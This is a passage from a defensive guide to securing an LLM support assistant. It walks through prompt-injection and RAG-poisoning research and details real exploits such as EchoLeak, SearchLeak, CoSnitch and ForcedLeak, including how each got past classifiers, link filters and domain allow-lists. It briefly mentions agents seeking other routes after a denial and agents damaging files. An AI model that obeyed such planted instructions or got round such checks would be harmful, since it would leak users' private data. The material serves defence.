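A public support assistant needs some handwritten rules. Progent and FIDES both assume that the user is honest, but a support assistant can't rely on this, because a dishonest customer's message would shape the rules or the program meant to provide the protection. In Progent, general rules written by people take priority over rules the LLM writes. A shop can use one to limit look-ups to the logged-in customer, whatever the customer's message asks for.

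Rules written from the first request also work badly when the agent discovers its task along the way. In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested several defences on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. With no attack under way, a GPT-4o-mini agent completed 6.7% of tasks with Progent and 46.7% without a defence. In a small adaptive test that Progent withstood, Narisetty and colleagues counted about 15 times as many model calls per task with Progent.

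ROPE, the system that Ma and colleagues propose, restricts where the value of each sensitive argument may come from. The shop could require that a refund's order number comes from the customer's own order records and that an email address comes from the customer's account. The agent can then make any sequence of calls, as long as those values come from the permitted sources. ROPE completed 36.7% of the tasks, with an attack success rate of 0.3%. Its developers ran the comparison themselves, but restricting sources seems to suit support work better than predicting which calls the agent will need, because nobody knows at the start what the order record will show.

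### What an attacker can still do

CaMeL, FIDES, Progent and ROPE control actions, so they do little to stop false text in an answer. In the kettle example, the deceived quarantined model could still give the customer a false support number. *SPA* (2026) partly addresses this by checking each item before displaying it. The output of SPA's quarantined model also inherits the labels of all its inputs, so an attacker can't make hostile text look trustworthy by having a model rewrite it. If an item fails the display check, the rest of the plan can still run, so the shop's refund could go through while the customer saw a standard message.

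An attacker can also try to make the model pass the wrong arguments to an allowed call. If a customer has bought two kettles, hostile text might lead the model to refund the more expensive one. Both order numbers come from the customer's own records, so a rule that checks where arguments come from would accept either.

Other leaks occur through what the system does rather than what it sends. If a program contacts a courier's website only when an order is worth more than £100, the courier learns something about the order's value even though no message mentions it. FIDES doesn't prevent such side channels, and Costa and colleagues argue that preventing them would rule out nearly every publicly visible action once an agent had read a secret. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two working side channels in their own system, one of which relied on errors an attacker could trigger.

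An agent's refusals can leak information. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a shared page that mixed real private records with invented ones and asked it to tidy up. The agent refused to delete the real records, which revealed which ones they were. This attack contains no injected instruction for a filter to find. Their defence, FlowSeal, labels records by owner and checks every call that writes or shares data. It cut leakage from 52.2% to 0.5% against a related attack that disguises the extraction as joint work on a document. With FlowSeal, the agent completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. FlowSeal still relies on a model for one step, comparing the proposed output with the protected records, but that model never sees the attacker's conversation.

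All these designs also fail if the labels are wrong at the source. An employee might copy a useful tip from a ticket into a help page, and the software would then label a stranger's words as the shop's own. Narisetty and colleagues note that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. The shop should treat it as untrusted instead. It should also label individual fields, because a delivery note sits in the same order record as the price.

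Labels can also be too cautious. *Sightline* (2026) uses the term "label creep" for labels that spread from inputs which had no effect on the result. This could block legitimate actions in Conflux, which allows an action only if everyone whose text influenced it has permission to take it. The author of an old ticket has no right to refund somebody else's kettle, so one harmless ticket in the context would block the refund. The assistant could avoid this by issuing the refund before it searches the tickets.

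Sightline instead estimates which inputs influenced a call and drops the labels of the rest. Using these reduced labels, a policy like that of FIDES blocked all 34 attack calls. That is encouraging, but 34 attempts are too few to rule out a failure rate of several per cent, and estimating influence loses some of the certainty that made labels attractive.

### When a summary replaces the user's words

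A checker that takes its rules from the user's request must distinguish the user's words from other text, and it can fail to do so in long conversations. When the text approaches the model's context limit, many agents have a model summarise the earlier turns and continue from the summary, a step called compaction.

*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the software inserted the summary as a user message, which is where a checker such as Progent looks for the request.

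To measure the effect, Fei and colleagues had Progent write new rules for each request. The agent completed a second task in 41 of 60 sessions with new rules, compared with 7 of 60 when the rules were fixed at the first request. In one experiment, the user stated the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice, written by an attacker, gave a different account number without any accompanying instruction. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. The rules that Progent derived from the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases, while rules derived from the user's own words never did.

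Better summaries would not reliably fix this. In a separate test with planted instructions, recent models flagged the attacker's account in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept it, but they mostly left it unmarked when the attacker presented it as ordinary data. Fei and colleagues prove why a limit exists. Let $p_L$ be the probability that a checker accepts a value from a legitimate record, and $p_A$ the probability that it accepts one from an attacker's imitation. For any checker that sees only text,

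$$p_L - p_A \le \mathrm{TV}$$

where TV is the total variation distance, the same measure of difference that Pant and colleagues used for representations inside a model. A perfect imitation makes the distance zero, so the checker has to accept both records equally often.

The solution is to have the agent read the summary while the checker reads the user's original messages, complete and in order. Fei and colleagues attach a cryptographic tag to each message on arrival and block all actions if a message is missing or altered. In 40 attacked tasks where the agent worked from a summary, no attacker's action succeeded, and the check took less than half a millisecond. The shop may not need the tags if its chat server already stores customers' messages where the assistant can't change them, because the checker can read them from there.

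CaMeL is less affected by compaction because it ties authority to individual values, but 3 of 36 attacks still succeeded against it after compaction. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examines another way permissions can outlast their purpose, in which software stores a user's approval and lets later actions reuse it. Dongol shows that even a single-use approval is risky if it covers a tool rather than an exact call, because an injected email can use up the approval before the intended email is sent.

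### Choosing a pattern for each task

A sensible rule is to use the most restrictive pattern that still completes the task. The choice depends mainly on how far untrusted text has to influence what the system does next. One assistant can use several patterns, provided the same monitor checks every action.

| What the task requires | Pattern | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| A choice among known actions, without reading the results | Action-selector | Open the password page |
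| Steps that the agent can list before it reads anything | Plan-then-execute | Look up an order and email a receipt |
| The same small judgement about many documents | Map-reduce | Count tickets about cracked lids |
| Untrusted text as material for an answer | Dual LLM | Suggest a repair from old tickets |
| Several steps with conditions, and values passed between them | Code-then-execute with labels | Check the policy, issue a refund and explain it |
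| A free choice of action based on untrusted text | None of the six | Do whatever a forwarded email asks |

Context minimization can be added to any row where the customer might try to talk the model into a particular answer.

For tasks like the one in the last row, the shop can try to reduce the decision to a yes or no, or to a short list of permitted actions. If that isn't possible, a person should approve the exact action, or the shop should leave the task to its staff.

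If the shop launches without the past tickets and the email tool, it can start with plan-then-execute and a few handwritten rules for look-ups and refunds. It will need a quarantined model when it adds the tickets later, so from the start it should keep the code that searches documents separate from the code that chooses tools.

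## Securing systems that retrieve documents

The shop can launch its assistant without the past tickets, but the staff will eventually want them back. The tickets contain years of fixes for faults that no help page covers, such as a kettle that keeps switching itself off because limescale has coated its sensor. They also contain customers' addresses, and anyone can add a ticket by making a complaint.

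### From a ticket to an answer

When a ticket enters the collection, software extracts its text and splits it into passages. The text may contain instructions or false information, and some of it may be invisible to staff. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* describes a job application whose hidden instructions lead an AI system to recommend an unqualified candidate. OWASP advises using extraction tools that ignore formatting and detect hidden content, and checking every document before adding it to the collection.

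The software then converts each passage into an embedding, the list of numbers that the search compares. *Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, a guide by the security vendor SecureLayer7, warns that an attacker with access to embeddings can reconstruct the approximate original text. It cites *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, a paper by Morris and colleagues. One way is to guess a text, convert the guess with the same embedding model, and revise it until the two lists of numbers nearly match. The shop should guard its index and backups as carefully as the tickets themselves, even though embeddings look meaningless to a person, and delete a ticket's embeddings whenever it deletes the ticket.

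An attacker can exploit a search that ranks passages by their similarity to the question. Aim Labs, the security team that discovered EchoLeak, found that adding random characters and swapping letters could reduce the similarity between a text and its altered copy to 0.7, on a scale where identical texts score 1. A phrase about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science were more similar to each other. A language model would probably still understand the altered copy, so an attacker could plant many copies that each match different questions.

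Odd spelling might reveal such copies, but the planted passages described in *SilentRetrieval* (2026) read fluently. In a collection of five million passages, they reached the top ten results for about 79% of queries. The attack failed most often because a reworded question led the search to other passages.

A search can also return passages that the user has no right to read. SC Media calls this a growing concern where several users or applications share one database of embeddings. The shop has this problem on a large scale because every customer is a user with private tickets.

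Finally, the model answers and the chat window displays the reply. The model may repeat a false claim from a passage, or the window may send private data to an attacker by loading an image.

### PoisonedRAG

Corpus poisoning means planting text in a collection so that the system gives a wrong answer. The text doesn't need to contain instructions to the model. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) identifies two conditions that a planted text must meet. The search must retrieve it for the question the attacker has chosen (the retrieval condition), and it must lead the model to the attacker's answer (the generation condition).

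Their method builds the text from two parts,

$$P = S \oplus I$$

where $\oplus$ means joining the parts end to end. The attacker first has an LLM write $I$, a passage of about 30 words that supports the false answer. If a model that reads only this passage doesn't give the false answer, the attacker asks for another version. This took about two attempts on average. For $S$, an attacker who knows nothing about the search system can simply use the question itself, because no text is more similar to a question than the question.

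Zou and colleagues tested the method on 100 factual questions, planting five texts per question in a collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. Google's PaLM 2, a leading model at the time, gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. Each planted text combined the question with a false passage. Planting only the false passages lowered the rate to 69%, because the search often missed them. Planting only the question lowered the rate to 3%, although the search retrieved it every time.

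A large collection gives little protection against this attack. Five planted texts are about 0.0002% of a collection of 2.7 million, but the system retrieved only five passages per question, so they could fill the whole result. The attack succeeded less often when the system retrieved more passages than the attacker had planted, because some of the results then had to be genuine.

The defences available at the time did little to stop the attack. Rewording the question before the search reduced the attack's success rate from 97% to 87%. Removing duplicates had no effect because the LLM had written each planted passage differently. A filter for unnatural text couldn't remove the planted passages without also rejecting many genuine ones.

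### Attacks with a single text

Five coordinated texts about one question are hard to plant unnoticed. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer.

Later results suggest that this is less of an obstacle than it sounds. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) repeated the attack on Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024, using 100 questions that require combining facts. The false answer appeared in 17 replies with nothing planted, 60 with one planted text and 96 with five. Either the model can follow one planted text even when it also sees correct ones, or the search often finds no correct text. Both possibilities matter for the shop, because its tickets cover many faults that its help pages don't.

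Newer attacks try to make a single text more persuasive. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compares several of them. One supports the false answer with invented expert citations, and another presents it as a recent correction to older sources. The paper's own attack, also called DenialRAG, names the correct answer and explains why it is supposedly wrong, in at most 100 words. In tests on eight models from four vendors, no attack was always the most successful, and each of five defences failed to stop some attacks.

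The fake correction would work particularly well against a shop. An attacker could write in a ticket that staff had confirmed a new 90-day limit for returns. A genuine ticket might describe a real policy change in the same words, so a model has little basis for rejecting the false one.

Reported success rates can overstate how often an attack misleads the model. Zhurekbay and colleagues count an attack as successful if the reply contains the attacker's answer, even if the reply mentions it only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong reviewed 20 replies in which the false answer appeared only after they added a defence. Six endorsed it, and the other 14 mentioned it while questioning or rejecting the planted evidence.

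Newer models are better at resisting some false claims in retrieved documents, but others still mislead them. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) found this by testing agents that solve security challenges using a library of write-ups, some of which contained planted claims. The agents used Claude, GPT-5.3 and Gemini models. In one challenge, an agent retrieved a false write-up but rejected its claim after finding code that contradicted it. The shop's assistant can similarly check a claim in a ticket about an order by looking up the order, but it can't check a repair tip if the ticket is the only source.

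### Defences against false passages

Dahal and Xiong also tested defences on 100 real search queries, each with one planted text. They counted the replies that contained the false answer, then had another LLM judge which replies endorsed it.

| Defence | Replies containing the false answer | Replies endorsing it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 42 |
| Prompt advising caution about unreliable evidence | 70 | 55 |
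| KeywordAgg, which combines separate answers from each passage | 42 | 20 |
| TrustRAG, which filters passages and resolves conflicts | 46 | 7 |

The cautious prompt made the results worse, raising endorsement from 35% to 61% on questions that require combining facts. This is surprising because one paragraph of warning stopped most planted instructions in Reflection AI's results. A likely reason is that Reflection AI told the model to ignore new actions, which gave it something definite to refuse, whereas a false passage contains no request to act.

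Cautious prompts don't always backfire. In *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026), telling a different model to look for contradictions reduced its endorsement of false claims from 34% to 24%. However, while reasoning, the model sometimes noticed a contradiction and still endorsed the false claim. A team that adds a cautious prompt should therefore measure its effects on false passages and injected instructions separately.

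TrustRAG did best, but it probably wouldn't do as well for the shop. It resolves conflicts partly by comparing passages with what the model learned in training, which can work for facts in Wikipedia, but the model never learned the shop's returns policy. It is also unclear how much TrustRAG harms ordinary answers, because the LLM judge couldn't decide whether its replies to 147 of 200 harmless questions in one set, and 139 of 200 in the other, were correct.

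Some detectors use only the search scores. A planted text often scores much higher than the genuine passages around it, so a large gap can reveal it. With a threshold set to flag about 1% of harmless searches, this method caught 59 of the 60 replies that contained the false answer when there was one planted text, but none of 96 when there were five. An attacker can defeat this defence by planting enough texts to fill the results, because they all score about equally well and leave no gap to detect.

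Yu and colleagues changed the system's structure instead. In Cordon-MAS, one model reads the documents and reduces them to short factual claims. An auditor then gives each claim a risk score

$$R = I \times (1 - S)$$

where $I$ measures how much the answer changes without the claim, and $S$ is the share of related claims from other documents that agree with it. The auditor rejects any claim that scores above 0.65. After a further check that the remaining claims can answer the question, another model writes the answer from those claims alone. This resembles the dual LLM pattern, with an added test for false facts.

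Across five sets of questions, Cordon-MAS reduced the attack success rate from 27.5% to 2.1%. It also declined to answer 40% of harmless questions, which would send 12,000 of the shop's conversations to staff each month. The answers it did give were more often correct, so the share of all questions answered correctly fell only from about 53% to 49%.

Under this formula, an attacker can also get past the auditor by planting documents that support each other. A false claim with an influence of 0.8 and no support scores 0.8, so the auditor rejects it. If the attacker plants a second document that agrees with the claim and one genuine document disagrees, support rises to one half and the score falls to 0.4. Planted documents that supported each other got past the auditor 70.3% of the time. At the shop, an attacker could plant them by opening tickets from two accounts.

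If a system accepts only information that most of the retrieved documents support, it can reject correct information. When a shop changes its returns policy, one new page contradicts hundreds of old tickets, so the system may use the outdated policy. The shop would do better to decide whose documents the system may use for each kind of question, and to allow only staff pages for questions about policy.

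### EchoLeak

False answers can do harm slowly, as customers act on them, but EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, could have exposed private data within seconds of an ordinary question. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats. Only employees can use it, but anyone can add text to what it searches by sending them an email.

Aim Labs showed that one email was enough. The employee didn't have to open it or click on anything, only to ask Copilot a question later. The attack got past the safeguards in this order:

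1. Microsoft had a classifier that looked for prompt injection. The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the classifier let it through.
2. The email covered many subjects, such as leave and staff onboarding, so one of its passages matched the employee's question.
3. Copilot put that passage in the same context as the employee's private data. The instructions told the model to take the most sensitive information there and add it to the end of a web address on the attacker's server.
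4. Copilot removed outside links from its replies, but its filter missed a form that gives the address separately from the link text.
5. A link still needs a click, so the attackers had the model write an image instead, which browsers load automatically.
6. The chat page told browsers to load images only from approved domains, so the image address pointed to a Microsoft Teams service on one of them. That service contacted the attacker's server and passed on the data.
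7. The email also asked that nobody mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so the reply didn't cite it as a source.

Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which finished fixing it on its own servers in May. The flaw became public on June 11. Microsoft said no customers had been affected, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously.

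Reddy and Gujral also consider which defences would have stopped the attack. They worked from published information and didn't reproduce the attack, so their conclusions are untested. The table adapts their suggestions to the steps above.

| What the attack needed | A design that would have prevented it |
|---|---|
| An outsider's email in the same context as private data | Use outside email only when the employee asks about it, and don't combine it with internal files |
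| An address written by the model | Have ordinary code create links from a list of known pages |
| An image that loads automatically | Display replies as plain text |
| An approved domain that fetches other addresses | Approve only exact addresses that can't forward a request |

The separation in the first row is the most dependable control because it works however the attacker phrases the email or writes the link. It also makes the product less useful, since employees often want to compare a supplier's email with an internal contract. The other three controls stop data from leaving and would help even if the email had deceived the model. A list of retrieved documents under each reply, written by code rather than the model, would have shown that the email was retrieved, but only after the data had left.

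### SearchLeak

A year later, researchers took data out of Copilot in a similar way. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), the discoverers' own account, describes a flaw that Microsoft rated critical and has since fixed (CVE-2026-42824). This attack needed one click on a link to Microsoft's real website. The link contained text for Copilot's search box, and Copilot treated that text as instructions. It searched the employee's mailbox and put the title of an email into an image address. Titles alone can be valuable because some contain login codes.

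Microsoft had a safeguard that made browsers show any image code in a Copilot reply as harmless text, but it took effect only when the reply was complete. Copilot displayed replies as the model wrote them, so by then the browser had already requested the image. The request went to Bing, an approved domain, whose image search fetched the attacker's address.

SearchLeak exposed problems that EchoLeak did not. It involved no planted document, so checking the collection would not have helped. Copilot also searched with the employee's own permissions and found only documents the employee was allowed to read. Finally, checking the finished reply is useless if the interface has already displayed part of it.

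Aim Labs had published the whole list of approved domains in its 2025 account of EchoLeak, and Bing was on it. The two accounts don't establish whether Bing's image search could already forward requests then. But the Teams service was known to do so, and somebody could have tested every other domain on the list for the same behaviour.

According to Invicti, OWASP's 2026 entry on improper output handling explicitly covers interfaces that fetch URLs automatically. The entry fell from fifth place to tenth, further than any other. Both Copilot attacks depended on automatic fetching, so the low rank is a poor reason to leave this check until last.

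### Bringing back the past tickets

The shop should begin with permissions. Each ticket gets a list of permitted readers, and the search considers only passages that the logged-in customer may read:

```
passages = search(question,
    where = public or owner == logged_in_customer())
```

The permission filter has to run before the search picks its results. If the search picks four passages first and three belong to other people, removing those three leaves the assistant with one, even if the collection holds more that the customer may read. Filtering first also keeps other people's text from reaching the model. OWASP likewise recommends an embedding database that enforces permissions itself.

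For the shop, this rule stops an accidental leak of a stranger's address and the planted kettle ticket. If only its author can retrieve a ticket, an attacker who plants one can deceive the assistant only in their own chat. The rule fails if the index keeps old permissions after the originals change, or if someone marks a private ticket as public. It also fails when the attacker acts through the customer's own session, as in SearchLeak.

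The rule stops customers from benefiting from fixes in other people's tickets, which is a serious loss. Staff can recover most of that value by writing public repair notes based on the tickets, without names or addresses. If 300 fixes are worth keeping and each note takes ten minutes, the notes would take 50 hours. An LLM could draft them, but a planted ticket could influence a draft, so staff would have to check each one before publication.

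Every note and ticket should carry a label listing its source, author and reviewer, and the software should copy the label to each passage when it splits the text. If somebody finds a false note, the shop can withdraw everything from the same source and use its logs to find the customers who received the advice. The label can't show that a claim is true, and a note added by an attacker with a stolen staff password would still have a trustworthy-looking label.

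The shop should therefore review who can write to the public part of the collection. It might find that forty people can edit help pages when only five ever do. It can remove the other accounts and require a second person to approve changes to policy pages. Reviewers will probably notice a paragraph about emailing order details to a stranger, but may miss a believable false repair tip. If following a tip could injure someone, as with opening an electrical appliance, they should check it against the manufacturer's manual.

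Some hostile text will get through anyway, or a customer will paste it into the chat. The chat window should display the model's words as plain text from the first character and load no outside images. If the shop wants product photographs, the model can supply a product number, and ordinary code can add the matching picture from the shop's own server. Help-page links can work the same way. Because the code supplies the web addresses, the model can't put a postcode in one.

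This control fails if the assistant has another way to request a web page. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes an attack on the personal version of Copilot that needed no image. After the user clicked one link, Copilot read private email, encoded the text so that content filters were less likely to recognise it, and added it to a web address. It then used its page-summary feature to visit that address. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in August 2026. Varonis saw no sign that criminals had used the flaw. The shop's assistant doesn't need to visit web addresses, so the shop can leave that ability out.

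CoSnitch is also a good argument for keeping secrets out of the context. The researchers asked Copilot why a link couldn't run a prompt without the user's approval, and used each refusal to ask another question. One of Copilot's explanations named an undocumented setting that was supposedly disabled. When the researchers added the setting to a link, the prompt ran automatically. Varonis doesn't establish whether the information about the setting came from Copilot's hidden instructions or from elsewhere, but the researchers obtained it without breaking into anything.

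The shop has to assume that customers can discover retrieved passages and tool results that the chat window doesn't show, just as they can discover its hidden instructions. For example, an order record may include a note from staff that they suspect the customer of fraud. The assistant doesn't need that note to answer a question about a kettle, so the order service should leave it out. The assistant does need some private data, such as a delivery address it has to confirm. To protect that data, the shop still depends on the permission filter and on the limits on where a reply can send it.

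## Securing tools: permissions, approvals and spending limits

The permission filter keeps one customer's tickets out of another customer's conversation, but it applies only to search. If the assistant's tools can read every order or pay any refund, an attacker who can't see the tickets could still use those tools to get other customers' order data or unauthorized refunds.

### The confused deputy

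A confused deputy is a program with broad rights that someone without those rights can misuse. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the company kept its billing records in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

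Hardy could not find a faulty line in the code that wrote the output. The compiler had two sources of authority, its own and the user's, and no way to specify which one to use. Hardy's solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants access to it. Users would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, so a user without a capability for the billing file could not direct the output there.

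The shop's assistant has the same flaw if it reads orders through one service account with access to all of them. Anyone can supply a customer number, just as anyone could supply the name of the billing file, and the account's access lets the look-up return that customer's orders.

The Supabase demonstration had the same problem. Supabase disputes that the coding assistant bypassed the database's access rules, because the database still enforces them and the assistant ran with higher privileges. Either way, the remedy is to change the account the assistant runs under.

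### Fewer tools, and narrower ones

The shop should first remove every tool that the assistant doesn't need for its present tasks. Larry Maccherone, who argued for fast feedback over more gates, disagrees. He told ReversingLabs that "the cure for excessive agency is more agency", because an agent with few powers can't find and repair its own security gaps. More agency may suit an agent that maintains software, but a support assistant has no repairs to make, so the shop loses nothing by withholding repair tools.

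The tools that remain should each do one job. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe an agent that installs security patches and can write anywhere in the file system. An insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs. With a tool that could only install approved patches, the agent could not have done this.

| General tool | Narrow replacement | What an attacker can no longer choose |
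|---|---|---|
| Run any database query | Look up one of this customer's orders | The table and the customer |
| Send an email | Email the receipt for an order | The recipient and the text |
| Pay an amount to an account | Refund an order to the original payment method | Where the money goes |

Supabase restricted its tools with a read-only mode, a limit to one project and a way to switch off groups of tools. It still calls prompt injection the main concern in read-only mode, because an attacker who wants to steal data only needs the agent to read it.

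### The customer's own rights, for a short time

The assistant should look up orders with the rights of the customer it is serving. When the customer logs in, the shop's login service can issue a token, a signed record containing the customer number, the permitted operations and an expiry time. The shop's code attaches the token to each call and never passes it to the model. The order service then returns only that customer's orders, and `look_up_order` no longer has a customer argument for the model to fill in. Like Hardy's capability, the token both identifies the records and authorises access to them.

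The six agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is done. They also recommend that systems check permission on every request. Their example is an agent that sorts support tickets. Its owner adds a scheduling component from another company and grants the component broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps relying on the old permission decisions, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

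Permissions can also vary by action. An article from the technical publisher O'Reilly proposes that an agent have no dangerous access by default and request it for one action at a time. The shop could let the assistant read orders throughout a conversation but permit a refund only after checking the order and amount.

Limiting the assistant to the customer's rights does not stop every attack, because a planted ticket can make it misuse those rights. For example, it could cancel an order that the customer is entitled to cancel but never asked to. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt therefore treat consent as a separate check from permission, and they point out that an attacker may do harm with authority it already holds. The shop still has to limit what each action can do.

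### Checking arguments and results

Code can check a tool call reliably only if the call has named fields. It can compare `amount=34.00` with a limit, but it can't reliably check a free-text request to the payment team. The O'Reilly article suggests letting the model extract a value from ordinary language and then checking that value against the company's own records. In its example, an agent may approve invoices only from registered suppliers, needs a person's approval above $10,000 and can never exceed $50,000. If the agent proposes to pay $1.2 million, the code rejects the call regardless of what led the model to make it.

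The code has to check whose record an action affects as well as whether the values look sensible. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cites an ABC News report about an AI assistant that, while booking gym classes for its user, removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the change. The user had not approved the removal, and apparently no attacker was involved. A booking system that compared the owner of each waiting-list entry with the logged-in user would have blocked the removal.

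Lists of approved destinations need regular checks too. In 2025 the security company Noma found a flaw, ForcedLeak, in Salesforce's Agentforce. An attacker could hide instructions in the description field of a sales enquiry. When an employee later asked Agentforce to process the enquiry, the agent sent customer data to a domain on Salesforce's trusted list. The domain's registration had lapsed, and the researchers had bought it for about five dollars.

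Tool results are untrusted too, so the order service should return the delivery note only when the customer asks about delivery, and a quarantined model can then read it. Code that checks a refund should read the price directly from the database, because text influenced by an attacker may have changed the copy in the model's context.

### The refund rule

The shop can write its refund rule in a few lines. This is the kind of rule that Progent or another reference monitor would enforce, but the shop can simply put it in the refund service:

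```
refund(session, order_id, amount):
    order = orders.find(order_id)
    refuse    if order does not exist
    refuse    if order.customer != session.customer
    refuse    if amount <= 0
    refuse    if order.refunded + amount > order.price_paid
    ask staff if order.refunded + amount > 50
    ask staff if automatic_refunds(last_24_hours) + amount > 500
    pay(order.original_payment_method, amount)
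    record the refund
```

The model supplies only the order number and the amount. The customer number comes from the login, and the price and past refunds come from the database. The rule adds past refunds to the new one, so an agent can't get around the £50 limit by refunding £30 twice. This matters even without an attacker. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another route when someone denies a request.

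If two £20 refunds arrive together when the daily total is £480, the service may check each against that total and approve both, even though together they exceed the limit. To prevent this, the service has to process refunds one at a time or reserve the money before paying. If the connection drops after a payment, the agent may repeat the call, so each request needs its own number and the service must ignore a number it has already handled.

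The rule doesn't check whether the kettle lid was cracked, so a customer with a real order can still get up to £50 by lying about the damage. This is why the rule also needs a daily limit.

### The most the shop can lose

With a daily limit on automatic refunds for the whole system, the most an attack can cost is

$$\text{maximum loss} = \text{daily limit} \times \text{days until someone stops it}$$

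With a daily limit of £500, an attack that staff notice and stop after three days costs at most £1,500. The £50 limit per order doesn't change this total, but it means the attacker needs at least ten orders a day to reach it. The maximum loss is the same however persuasive the planted text is and however many customers retrieve it.

The figure depends on how the limit defines a day. If the limit resets at midnight, a 72-hour attack that starts at 11 p.m. touches four calendar days and could cost £2,000. The rule above avoids this by applying the limit to the previous 24 hours. The calculation also leaves out refunds that staff approve, which need a separate limit.

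A limit of £500 would be too low for the whole shop. At the earlier guess of one refund in every ten conversations, 1,000 conversations a day would produce about 100 refunds, worth £3,400 at £34 each. The assistant would pay the first 14 and send the other 86 to staff, who would need nearly three hours a day to handle them. Honest customers would hit the limit every day, so staff could not treat reaching it as a sign of an attack.

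The same £500 daily limit works well if the shop first opens the assistant to a tenth of its customers. Their legitimate refunds would average £340 a day, so a day that reached £500 would be worth investigating. At full traffic, a limit with the same margin would be £5,000 a day, and the shop could lose up to £15,000 over three days. Noticing the attack within one day would cut the maximum loss to £5,000, so checking the refund total daily may help more than tightening the limit.

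### Which actions need a person

Human approval is most useful for actions that are costly or hard to undo and that code can't evaluate. The six agencies cite system resets and the deletion of critical records as examples. They also advise that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval, because a deceived agent could exempt its own next action.

The approver also needs a reason to refuse a harmful action. Customers can confirm a new delivery address because a wrong one would hurt them. They have no such reason to refuse their own refund, so staff must approve large refunds.

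The evidence on how well people review permission prompts is discouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

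Anthropic was promoting an automated reviewer, which blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than at work. But the fall from 17% to 5% is hard to explain by the setting alone, and it fits the accounts of practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?*, who describe clicking through familiar prompts out of fatigue and time pressure.

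Adding a person to an automated check may achieve little. Anthropic's automated reviewer alone stopped 89.0% of the commands, missing about one in nine. The testers caught only six of the commands it missed, so the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

People did better in a shorter experiment with clearer prompts, which described each action in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve or refuse every action refused about 60% of the unwanted ones. They approved a call to the airport 88% of the time but a public post about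 the user's travels only 21% of the time, which suggests that they were reading the prompts.

Another group in Yan's study first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved 66.8% of the unwanted actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that was asked to approve every action. The groups aren't strictly comparable, because a "never" rule removed some actions before anyone saw a prompt, and some of the later participants were assigned to the rules group without randomisation. Still, the study gives the shop no reason to expect that customers who set their own rules will be safer.

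### What the approver should see

Users cannot judge an action carefully from a poor approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists two products whose basic prompt gives no context and only asks whether to allow an action.

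*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a plain summary of the action, a sign of how easily someone can reverse it, the agent's reasons, and buttons to approve, reject or modify. If nobody answers, the agent should wait. Most of this is sensible, but the agent's reasons need care. If a planted ticket has deceived the model, its explanation may repeat the attacker's story in the shop's own style. The approval screen should put facts from the shop's records first and label the model's explanation as unverified:

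```
Refund £62.00 to the card ending 4417
Order 90317, air fryer, delivered 9 days ago, paid £62.00
Earlier refunds to this customer: 3 in 60 days
Text that influenced this request: customer's message, 1 photograph
Reversible: no
```

The whole request should fit on the screen. Supabase warns of attacks that push the important part of a tool call out of view.

The shop should also keep approvals rare. If one refund in ten exceeds £50, staff see about ten requests a day at full traffic, or ten hours of work a month at two minutes each. That is a tenth of the time needed to approve every refund, and no one person has to answer 50 prompts in a row. The shop can also reduce the number of requests by having staff approve a whole plan instead of each step. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read the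 plans, though they may reject many for being unhelpful rather than unsafe.

The shop can test its reviewers much as Anthropic did, by occasionally adding a fake refund request that should be rejected to the queue. If staff catch only one in seven, approval is stopping few bad refunds, and the limits in code need to be tight enough to work without it.
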